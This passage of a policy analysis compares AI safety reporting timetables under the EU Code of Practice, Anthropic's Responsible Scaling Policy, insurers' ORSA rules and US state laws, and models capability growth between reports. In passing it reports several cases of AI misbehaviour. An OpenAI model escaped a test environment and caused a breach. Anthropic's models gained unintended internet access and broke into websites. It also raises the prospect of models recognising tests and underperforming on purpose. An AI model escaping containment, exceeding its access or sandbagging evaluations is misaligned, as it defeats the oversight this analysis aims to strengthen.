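After the breach, the relevant deadline was the five-day one, which would have started when OpenAI knew, or had good reason to suspect, that its model was responsible. The Code doesn't specify who in the company has to know. An engineer may see an alert days before a manager connects it with a breach at another organisation. If the five days start only when the manager makes that connection, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report.

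It is uncertain whether the deadline applied to an unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) said in September that OpenAI had submitted a report despite the uncertainty. That report probably concerned Hugging Face. Judging whether it was on time would require knowing when OpenAI first suspected its model and when it filed.

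A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had submitted no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The AI Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights rules. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches by name, but the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them. A company that has signed the Code might therefore have to report a breach even when its duty under the Act is open to dispute.

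The strongest case is for a report within five days of when OpenAI first reasonably suspected that its model had caused the breach. Hugging Face suffered the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, although the AI Office couldn't yet impose fines.

Even a report on the fifth day would have come too late to prevent the breach. The Code's second draft encouraged companies to report near misses to the AI Office as well, but the final version includes them only as background to serious incidents. If companies had to send a short notice within two weeks of a model's escape from a test environment, the AI Office would have heard about the first signs by mid-June, weeks before the breach became public.

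## The yearly reassessment of the Framework and the cycles developers set themselves

A company follows its Framework when it writes a Model Report, so a fault in the Framework will affect every report, however promptly the company updates the reports. For example, the Framework may set the limit for hacking ability too high, or rely on tests that newer models can recognise. The Code therefore has a separate timing rule for the Framework, with a longer interval than the six months for the most capable models' reports.

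### What makes a Framework assessment due

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to assess their Framework at least every 12 months, counted from the model's release. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined".

A Framework might be inadequate because it has no risk tiers for a danger that the company's next model will pose. A company can also fail to adhere to its Framework, even if the procedures are good, for example when staff stop running the monthly tests that the Framework requires.

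Samwald and colleagues give three examples of grounds for an early assessment:

- The company will change how it develops models, and this could foreseeably make the risks of at least one model unacceptable.
- Serious incidents or near misses, involving its own models or similar ones, suggest that the risks of at least one of its models are unacceptable.
- The risks from at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or the model has gained capabilities.

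A jump in capability doesn't always require both a new Model Report and a new Framework assessment. In the earlier hacking example, the company should probably update its Model Report after the new tool raises the model's score. But its Framework already specifies what happens at higher scores, so it may still be adequate. If the company instead discovered that its models could recognise the hacking test and underperform on purpose, its testing method would be in doubt for every model it sells.

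The words "will be" also mean that a company planning to hand most of its research over to AI agents in the autumn should reassess its Framework before then if the change could undermine it.

### Counting the 12 months

For a model released on 1 March 2027, the assessment is due by 1 March 2028. If the company finds that the Framework needs changes, it must make them "without undue delay" and include a changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed. The company has five business days after confirming the update to give the AI Office access to it, so an update confirmed on Friday 31 March 2028 would be due by Friday 7 April.

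It is less clear how many assessments a company with several models must do. Suppose it releases one in January, one in May and one in September 2027. Each release might start its own yearly cycle, which would mean three assessments a year. The company might instead keep a single cycle that began with its first release. It could even argue that each release restarts the 12-month period, in which case a company with a new model every four months would never reach the limit. A single yearly cycle seems the most sensible reading, since the Framework covers the whole company and "every 12 months" suggests a recurring duty. But Measure 1.3 refers only to "the model", which leaves the question open.

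A signatory that released a model in August 2025, when the AI Act's obligations began, should have reassessed its Framework by August 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether any company did. The AI Office may not know either, because Measure 1.4 gives it access to the Framework and its updates but not to the assessment, and a company that concludes nothing needs to change has no update to send.

### A year back and a year ahead

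The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company considers whether its procedures suit the risks, given how it develops, sells and uses its models now and expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists each time it departed from the Framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and identifies anything it must do to keep following the Framework. If it might fail to do so in future, it must also plan how to prevent this.

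Looking 12 months ahead fits a yearly interval, because an assessment finished in March 2028 should then remain useful until March 2029. As with the ORSA, this works only if the forecast is roughly right. The Framework includes the date by which the company expects to exceed its highest risk tier so far, and this forecast would be easy to check. If a company expected this in late 2028 and it happened in June 2027, its planning was off by more than a year. Measure 1.3 requires companies to keep the estimates up to date, but it doesn't list a badly missed estimate as a ground for reassessing the rest of the Framework. It would be a good addition, since both dates would be on record, leaving little to dispute.

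### The insurance rule that matches it

The Framework assessment is more like insurers' review of their written policies than like the ORSA, though the ORSA is also yearly. Article 41(3) of the Solvency II Directive requires insurers to have written policies on risk management, internal control, internal audit, pay and, where relevant, outsourcing. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted for 2027 onwards, insurers must review these policies at least annually and adapt them to any significant change in the area concerned.

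The river-valley insurer performs an ORSA to find out how much capital a flood could cost it. When it reviews its risk-management policy, it considers whether it has a sensible way of measuring flood risk. A developer assessing its Framework does the same for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The yearly review of the ORSA policy, described earlier, is similar but smaller in scale.

The rules for the Framework differ from those for insurers' policies in several ways. The Framework contains forecasts and limits on acceptable risk as well as procedures, so reviewing it involves some judgement about the risks themselves. Article 41(3) requires insurers to make sure they implement their policies, but not to list their breaches once a year. It also doesn't require them to send each revised policy to the supervisor, whereas signatories must send Framework updates within days.

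The largest difference concerns small companies. From 2027, small and non-complex insurers may review their policies only every five years, unless the supervisor wants a shorter interval. The Code mentions simpler ways for smaller AI companies to comply, but Measure 1.3 does not give them a longer interval. This seems right, because a five-year-old AI safety policy would today date from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

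### From computing power to the calendar

Before the Code existed, AI companies wrote safety policies with their own timetables for testing, many of them tied to computing power. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. All three companies have since replaced these versions.

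A trigger based on computing use adapts to the pace of development, because a company that trains faster has to test sooner. But it can miss improvements that need little extra computing, such as a new tool, so testing at fixed time intervals is a useful supplement.

In October 2024, a review found that Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit it had set itself (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush when drawing out what a model can do.

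The three-day delay hardly matters, but anyone could measure it because the policy gave a specific number of days. A requirement to finish within a "reasonable" time would not have allowed that. The episode also shows the weakness of a schedule that a company sets for itself, since Anthropic responded to a missed deadline by doubling the interval. Its reason was fair, and a regulator might have agreed to the change, but Anthropic didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

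Anthropic also had trouble with a trigger based on capability. Its policy required a special argument about risk once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. By the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the company found it hard to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and the judgement had become more subjective than the company wanted. It therefore promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Deciding whether a model is clearly more capable still takes judgement, but it is easier than deciding whether the model can automate research. Anthropic published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

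### Anthropic's current cycle

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the public can use, plus any internal models the company considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports.

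Each report also has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and must be complete up to that date. The information in the latest Risk Report should therefore never be more than about seven months old, whereas the figures in an ORSA can be as much as two years old. Measure 1.3 has no equivalent date for Framework assessments, though one would be easy to add.

Anthropic will also publish an analysis between Risk Reports if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It will do the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend).

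The 30-day rule is stricter than the Code's "reasonable" time, and it plainly applies to internal models, whose status under the AI Act is disputed. But the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be long after staff begin using the model. Unlike the Code's triggers, neither rule covers an incident that shows an already analysed model is more dangerous than the company thought.

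Anthropic's policy, like the Code, sets a slower cycle for reviewing procedures and compliance. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This resembles the adherence part of a Framework assessment, except that an outsider carries it out.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the Framework it sends to the AI Office, because the company puts legal requirements that go beyond the policy into separate documents. Meeting the policy's deadlines is therefore not evidence that Anthropic complies with the Code, but the company's record on those deadlines is still the most useful public record of how a developer keeps to a reporting schedule.

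### Whether the reports came on time

Anthropic's first report under the new policy was its Risk Report of February 2026. The next, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, came out on 14 August, which was on time because the policy had taken effect less than six months earlier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it covered the period to 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication. Anthropic used almost all the time it had allowed itself, both for issuing the report and for the gap between the end of the period covered and publication. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

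*Anthropic Risk Report*, a thezvi blog commentary on the August edition, criticizes the 30-day gap as too long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. But the gap adds less delay than the interval between reports, which is at least three months. Cutting the gap to ten days would make the oldest information about three weeks fresher, while shortening the interval from six months to three would make it three months fresher.

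Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that its staff were already using it heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. If Anthropic had reported only at release, outsiders might never have had an assessment of the new model, because thezvi expects it to stay internal.

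But a company can only report the problems it has found. The Next Web's headline came from the report's disclosure that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, almost twice the longest gap allowed between Risk Reports. thezvi points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had not discovered this through its regular schedule. It noticed only when an incident at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records, which supports the Code's decision to count incidents with similar models as a reason to reassess.

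Outside reviews take longer to appear. METR published its opinion of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May. For the August report, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only in certain cases, and it asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. The dates on which METR received the reports aren't public, so its reviews may well have been on time. The public still waited nine to twelve weeks after the August report for an independent opinion on these sections.

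One advantage of the delay was that METR (2026) could use evidence that had appeared since Claude Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests. METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate, but accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of this newer evidence. It also recommended that Anthropic report measures that give earlier warning of progress in AI.

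Anthropic also sets target dates for improving its safeguards in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments. Anthropic has met at least one of them early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its target date was 1 January 2027 for building an internal method that finds ways around its filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so, and it finished on 6 October 2026.

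### A threshold crossed between reports

In November 2026, Anthropic announced an important change in its risks through a channel unrelated to AI safety rules. Its policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have without the speedup. In the August report, Anthropic judged that it had not met this threshold, though with less confidence than before.

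The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its business risks to investors in a prospectus. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the 26 October version didn't mention that the threshold was close. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that in the past it had noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it added that it had now met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

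The announcement came less than three months after the August report and about three months before the latest date for the next one. The policy's rules for extra reports probably didn't apply. They concern models the company already has, and the day before the announcement Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The news came out sooner than the safety schedule required because investors needed current information.

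METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, the August report was out of date on this point when it appeared, and a shorter interval wouldn't have helped, because the difficulty was in recognising the change.

The wording of the threshold helped. Anthropic counts it as met when the company observes "or expects" a doubling, so it didn't have to wait for the acceleration to show up in its results. Measure 1.3 is also forward-looking. A signatory that expects AI to speed up its own research this much should at least consider whether its Framework will remain adequate, and record its answer. But even if it reassessed the Framework immediately, the AI Office would receive only the updated version, and only after the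 company had confirmed it.

### How often companies rewrite their policies

Anthropic's version history also gives some idea of whether a yearly review of the Framework is frequent enough. The company kept its first policy for almost 13 months, longer than Measure 1.3 would now allow between assessments. In 2026 it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July, about one a month.

Some changes were small, such as the clarification in Version 3.1 that the research threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Others affected what the company had to report. Version 3.3, for example, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for extra analyses between Risk Reports.

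Frequent revision keeps a policy current, but it can also let a company avoid a commitment that has become inconvenient. thezvi expects AI companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when it is about to apply. An insurer could likewise lower the capital ratio set in its ORSA policy just before falling share prices pushed its actual ratio below the old one. The Code's changelog helps prevent this because the company has to explain each change to the AI Office. A yearly assessment remains useful even for a company that revises its policy every month, since small edits don't require anyone to check whether staff followed the old version.

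### The timetables in US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts similar intervals into law for large developers of the most advanced models. They must review their published safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it. The law has no equivalent of the Code's 15-business-day extension. Because the documents are public, anyone can see when one is late.

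California requires developers to send their summaries on internal use to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and tell the office about in writing. Three months is therefore better understood as a default than a limit, since a developer could propose a longer interval. New York's RAISE Act, which also calls for such summaries, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

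Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. An audit could catch a developer that has stopped following its own framework, which the company may be slow to admit in a self-assessment. But a yearly audit can't replace more frequent risk reports. If a developer misses a test whose result the supervisor needed in March, an auditor who discovers this in December can't supply that result.

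| Review or report | Main subject | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| Framework assessment under the Code | Procedures and compliance | 12 months |
| Insurers' policy review | Procedures | 12 months, or up to 5 years for small insurers |
| Anthropic's outside compliance review | Compliance | About 12 months |
| California's framework review | Procedures | 12 months |
| Illinois's audit, from 2028 | Outside check on the developer | 12 months |
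| Model Report update under the Code | Risks of a company's most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Risks of public models and some internal ones | 3 to 6 months |
| California's and New York's summaries | Risks from internal use | 3 months by default |

Companies and lawmakers have mostly settled on yearly reviews of procedures and reports on AI risks every three to six months. The Code follows this pattern, but its six-month update has exceptions and covers only a company's most capable models, while Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model. The Code also requires no regular report on models that a company uses only internally. The AI Office could ask signatories for the quarterly summaries they already have to prepare for California. This would add little work, and the Office would learn about some of these models months before their release.

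## How far AI capabilities move between reports, and which timing rules catch the change

Whether three, six or twelve months is a sensible reporting interval depends on how much AI models change in that time. Researchers have measured this in several ways and disagree about how fast AI is improving, and even more about how well it does ordinary work, but none of their results suggests that a developer's models stay the same for a year.

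### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model can complete about half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

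A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person new to the project two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and someone who already knew the project might also need less than two hours.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) since 2019, but only 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

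Even people who study the trend closely have underestimated it. In January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks that long, so the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end of that range is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

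The doubling time matters more than the horizon for setting a reporting interval, and it is also more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the doubling time could change too, but this possible bias remains untested.

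### Research ability and real work

A supervisor has particular reason to track how well models do AI research, because models that speed up research could make every other ability grow faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

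In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's research in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind these figures. The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, but it can't keep growing at that rate for long because it can't exceed 100%. Another of the company's measures rose much less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of the next research step matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

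METR, which had access to internal data, examined the effect on Anthropic's overall progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the main estimate, which is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the pace would halve the doubling time. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

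Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also found that AI is automating some parts of research while people stay involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In late November, though, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Even steady progress makes a report go out of date at a constant rate.

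Models also do much worse at ordinary work than their test results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. According to Faisal's summary, the models could complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

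A pilot experiment gives a more direct idea of how much a better model helps its users. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was one task, but a gain of that size seems more consistent with everyday experience than a sixteenfold one.

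The doubling time for dangerous abilities is therefore uncertain. Three months is a reasonable fast case, close to both METR's latest trend and the *TasteVal* result. Seven months, roughly METR's older trend, is a reasonable slow case.

### How often the best model changes

In 2026, developers usually replaced their best public models after two to seven months. METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June (METR, 2026), and Anthropic replaced the model with Mythos 5.2 about five months later. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June (METR, 2026). GPT-6 Astra was available by the end of September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so OpenAI replaced its best model twice in about five months.

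Google went longer without a new model above its cheaper Flash class. More than seven months passed before it began offering Gemini 4 Argon to selected users in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 30 for Google's previous model above the Flash class. A Flash model released in between scored 41. A supervisor who received a report on each new model would have seen about half of the rise with the Flash model and the rest with Argon.

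AI capabilities can also improve without a release, when a company starts using a new model internally or when outsiders find a way to get better results from an old one. It is therefore plausible to assume that a leading developer's capabilities jump significantly four times a year, though nobody has counted the jumps.

### Why capability is not the same as risk

A model's risks don't necessarily quadruple when its time horizon does. The same proportional rise in the horizon can also reflect different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizon for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold rise from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

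Different abilities also grow at different speeds. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the top overall score on an Epoch AI index, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, 167 to 164. A supervisor worried about hacking would want the software engineering result, and one worried about weapons would want a test that may not be in either index.

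Risk often depends on whether a model's capabilities cross a threshold. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and the attacker can't manage the last two without help. A model that improves from completing three steps to six adds little risk, while a smaller improvement, from eight to ten, may make the attack possible.

Risk also depends on access, safeguards and a model's own tendencies. When Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for some contractors, the risk rose even though its models became no more capable. A stronger model with better filters could be safer than the one it replaces. Capability growth is therefore useful for deciding when to reassess risk, but much less useful for predicting the result.

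### Growth between two reports

If a measure doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months. For example, a measure that doubles every three months doubles four times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 16.

| Time between reports | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
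| 3 months | 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 102 times | 11 times |

With a seven-month doubling time, the measure grows 3.3-fold in a year. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows almost as much in six months. So if yearly reports were frequent enough under the older trend, they would now need to come every six months to keep the growth between reports about the same.

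T should be the age of the evidence, including the time taken to prepare the report. An insurer that completes its annual ORSA as slowly as the rules permit can leave its supervisor with two-year-old figures. If the insurer's risks grew as quickly as AI abilities do in the fast case, they would be 256 times as large after two years. Anthropic's Risk Reports should never be more than about seven months old, and growth at the same rate over seven months gives a factor of about five.

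The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If it were three months in the first half of a year and one and a half months in the second, the measure would grow 64-fold that year instead of 16-fold. Growth could also slow, for instance if developers ran short of computing power. A supervisor would do better to revise the reporting interval when new measurements appear than to fix it for a decade.

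### Sudden jumps

Smooth growth describes the whole industry well over several years, but a single company's best model improves in jumps. Suppose these jumps occur randomly and independently, at an average of four a year. The chance of at least one in T months is then 1 − e^(−T/3).

That gives a 28% chance of a jump between monthly reports, 63% between quarterly ones, 86% between six-monthly ones and 98% between annual ones. An annual report would almost certainly be out of date before the next one. Even with monthly reports, more than a quarter of months would include a jump that went unreported until the next report, so companies also need triggers.

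Triggers reduce the average reporting lag. A jump in capabilities at a random time goes unreported for T/2 on average, where T is the time between scheduled reports. If triggers catch a share p of the jumps immediately, only the rest go unreported until the next scheduled report, so the average lag over all jumps is (1 − p)T/2.

| Time between scheduled reports | Average lag with no triggers | If triggers catch half the jumps | If triggers catch three quarters |
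|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 0.25 months | 0.125 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months | 0.375 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

An annual cycle whose triggers catch three quarters of the jumps has the same average lag, 1.5 months, as a six-monthly cycle whose triggers catch half (0.25 × 6 = 0.5 × 3). A supervisor could therefore choose between demanding more reports and getting companies to notice more changes.

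The two cycles differ more than this average suggests. A jump that the triggers miss could go unreported for almost a year under the annual cycle and for six months under the other. Those missed jumps may well be the most worrying, because a company is more likely to overlook a subtle change in an internal model than a product launch.

The calculation also assumes that a triggered report arrives immediately. If it takes two months, the annual cycle's average lag rises to 0.75 × 2 + 1.5 = 3 months, and the six-monthly cycle's to 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 = 2.5 months. The annual cycle does worse because it relies more on triggered reports. If the rules require those reports within a "reasonable" time instead of by a deadline, nobody can calculate the difference.

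The formula also treats all jumps as equally serious and assumes that a scheduled assessment always finds them. These simplifications favour every schedule equally. Nobody knows the value of p for AI developers, and insurers' experience in the pandemic doesn't provide one.

### When watching beats a timetable

Engineers designing control systems face a similar choice. A controller can measure a temperature every ten seconds, for example, or only after the temperature has changed by half a degree. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) shows which method keeps the error smaller.

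In the simplest case, a quantity wanders randomly away from its target, and the controller can bring it back at once at each measurement. If the controller measures at a fixed interval h, the average squared error is h/2, in suitable units. If it acts only when the quantity has moved a set distance, chosen so that it still acts once every h on average, the average squared error is h/6, a third of that. The fixed timetable does worse because it uses some measurements when little has changed and responds late to large movements.

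A measurement corresponds to a report under a reporting rule. The result supports triggers and suggests setting them by the size of the change. A company could report each time a model's success rate on a dangerous task had risen by ten percentage points, whether that took two weeks or eight months. The factor of three doesn't carry over, because AI capabilities mostly rise instead of wandering up and down. If they rose at a constant rate, a fixed schedule and triggers would produce reports on the same dates, and triggers would have no advantage.

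The result assumes that someone watches the quantity continuously, a condition that reporting rules often fail to meet. A developer that tests a model's hacking ability only every six months can't respond to a rise any sooner than it could under a six-monthly schedule. The interval between light tests may therefore matter more than the interval between reports.

Unlike a temperature sensor, a developer can also lose something by reporting. If it notices a dangerous new ability, it may have to delay a product or restrict its customers, and it is usually the only party watching for one.

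### Three jumps under both sets of rules

Three hypothetical changes show how the ORSA's rules and the Code's would apply to the same AI developer. The company sells an older model, released in 2026, and a stronger one, released on 1 July 2027. Each change happens on 1 September 2027.

Under the ORSA rules, the insurer's board approves the yearly assessment on 30 June, and the supervisor gets the report by 14 July. An extra assessment takes six weeks, and the insurer then uses the full two weeks allowed for delivery. Under the Code, an update with no fixed deadline also takes six weeks, followed by five business days for delivery.

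**A released upgrade.** The company trains its stronger model further and releases the improved version on 1 September. The Code requires it to finish the updated Model Report before the release. If it approves the updated report on 31 August, it must give the AI Office access by 7 September, or up to 15 business days later if it qualifies for a delay. Under the ORSA's rules, the company would have to estimate the upgrade's effect before the launch but would fully assess the new risks only afterwards, so the supervisor would get the report on 27 October.

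Suppose a company's staff begin using a stronger model on 1 September 2027, and the company uses it only internally until releasing it on 1 February 2028. Under the ORSA's rules, this could call for an extra assessment, with a report on 27 October. Under the Code, the Model Report is due on 1 February, unless the internal use already counts as placing the model on the market, in which case it is due on 1 September. The AI Office may have known since before training began that a large model was coming, but not what it could do.

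Suppose outside researchers publish a technique that makes the older model far better at hacking. Both regimes require the company to respond if it recognises how much has changed. It would send the updated Model Report on 20 October and the ORSA report on 27 October.

The dates are very different if the company wrongly decides that the change isn't significant.

| Change on 1 September 2027 | ORSA rules, if the company acts on the trigger | ORSA rules, if it doesn't | Code, if it acts on the trigger | Code, if it doesn't |
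|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released upgrade | 27 October 2027 | 14 July 2028 | 7 September 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Stronger internal model | 27 October 2027 | 14 July 2028 | 1 February 2028, or 1 September 2027 if it already counts as on the market | The same |
| Outside discovery about the older model | 27 October 2027 | 14 July 2028 | 20 October 2027 | No fixed date |

The Code, whose rules are built around releases, works best for the upgrade. The January date in that case comes from the six-month update, which applies even if the company claims that its safety argument still holds. For the internal model, the ORSA could produce a report three months before the Code's usual date, but only if the company starts the assessment itself.

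The gap is largest for the outside discovery. The six-month update may not cover the older model, so a company that ignores the trigger may never have to report the discovery. An insurer in the same position would have to consider such a discovery by the following summer, more than ten months later, because its yearly ORSA covers everything it does.

The insurers' rules don't work well overall. A company that misjudged all three changes would not report them until July 2028. In the fast case, its best model's abilities could by then have grown more than elevenfold since September. But the ORSA has one useful feature that the Code lacks, a date by which the company must have reconsidered all its risks together. Setting such a date every few months would limit the delay in all three cases.

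### Objections to more frequent reporting

Naam's comparison suggests that AI is improving more slowly at real work than in tests, so supervisors may not need reports so often. If the true doubling time were a year, abilities would grow by about 41% in six months, and an annual report with reasonable triggers might be enough.

Only some of the risks under the Code depend on how well a model does office work. Hacking resembles the tasks on which models improve fastest, because it is easy to check whether a piece of code breaks into a computer. Open-ended judgement has improved more slowly. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and none was good enough. The slower trend may therefore be a better guide to some risks than to others, which would justify updating different parts of a report at different intervals.

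A more general objection is that frequent evaluations take a lot of staff time. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, including checks by several people. A company that repeated work like this every month for each risk and each model would need a large staff, who would then have less time to improve the safeguards.

Each extra report brings less benefit than the last. Without triggers, moving from annual to six-monthly reports cuts the average lag by three months and adds one report a year. Moving from six-monthly to quarterly reports cuts it by another month and a half and adds two. Moving from quarterly to monthly cuts it by one month and adds eight. This is a good argument against full monthly reports, but a much weaker one against six-monthly or quarterly reports, particularly for a company that already assesses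 a new model every few months and can reuse the work. Light tests can cover the time between reports.

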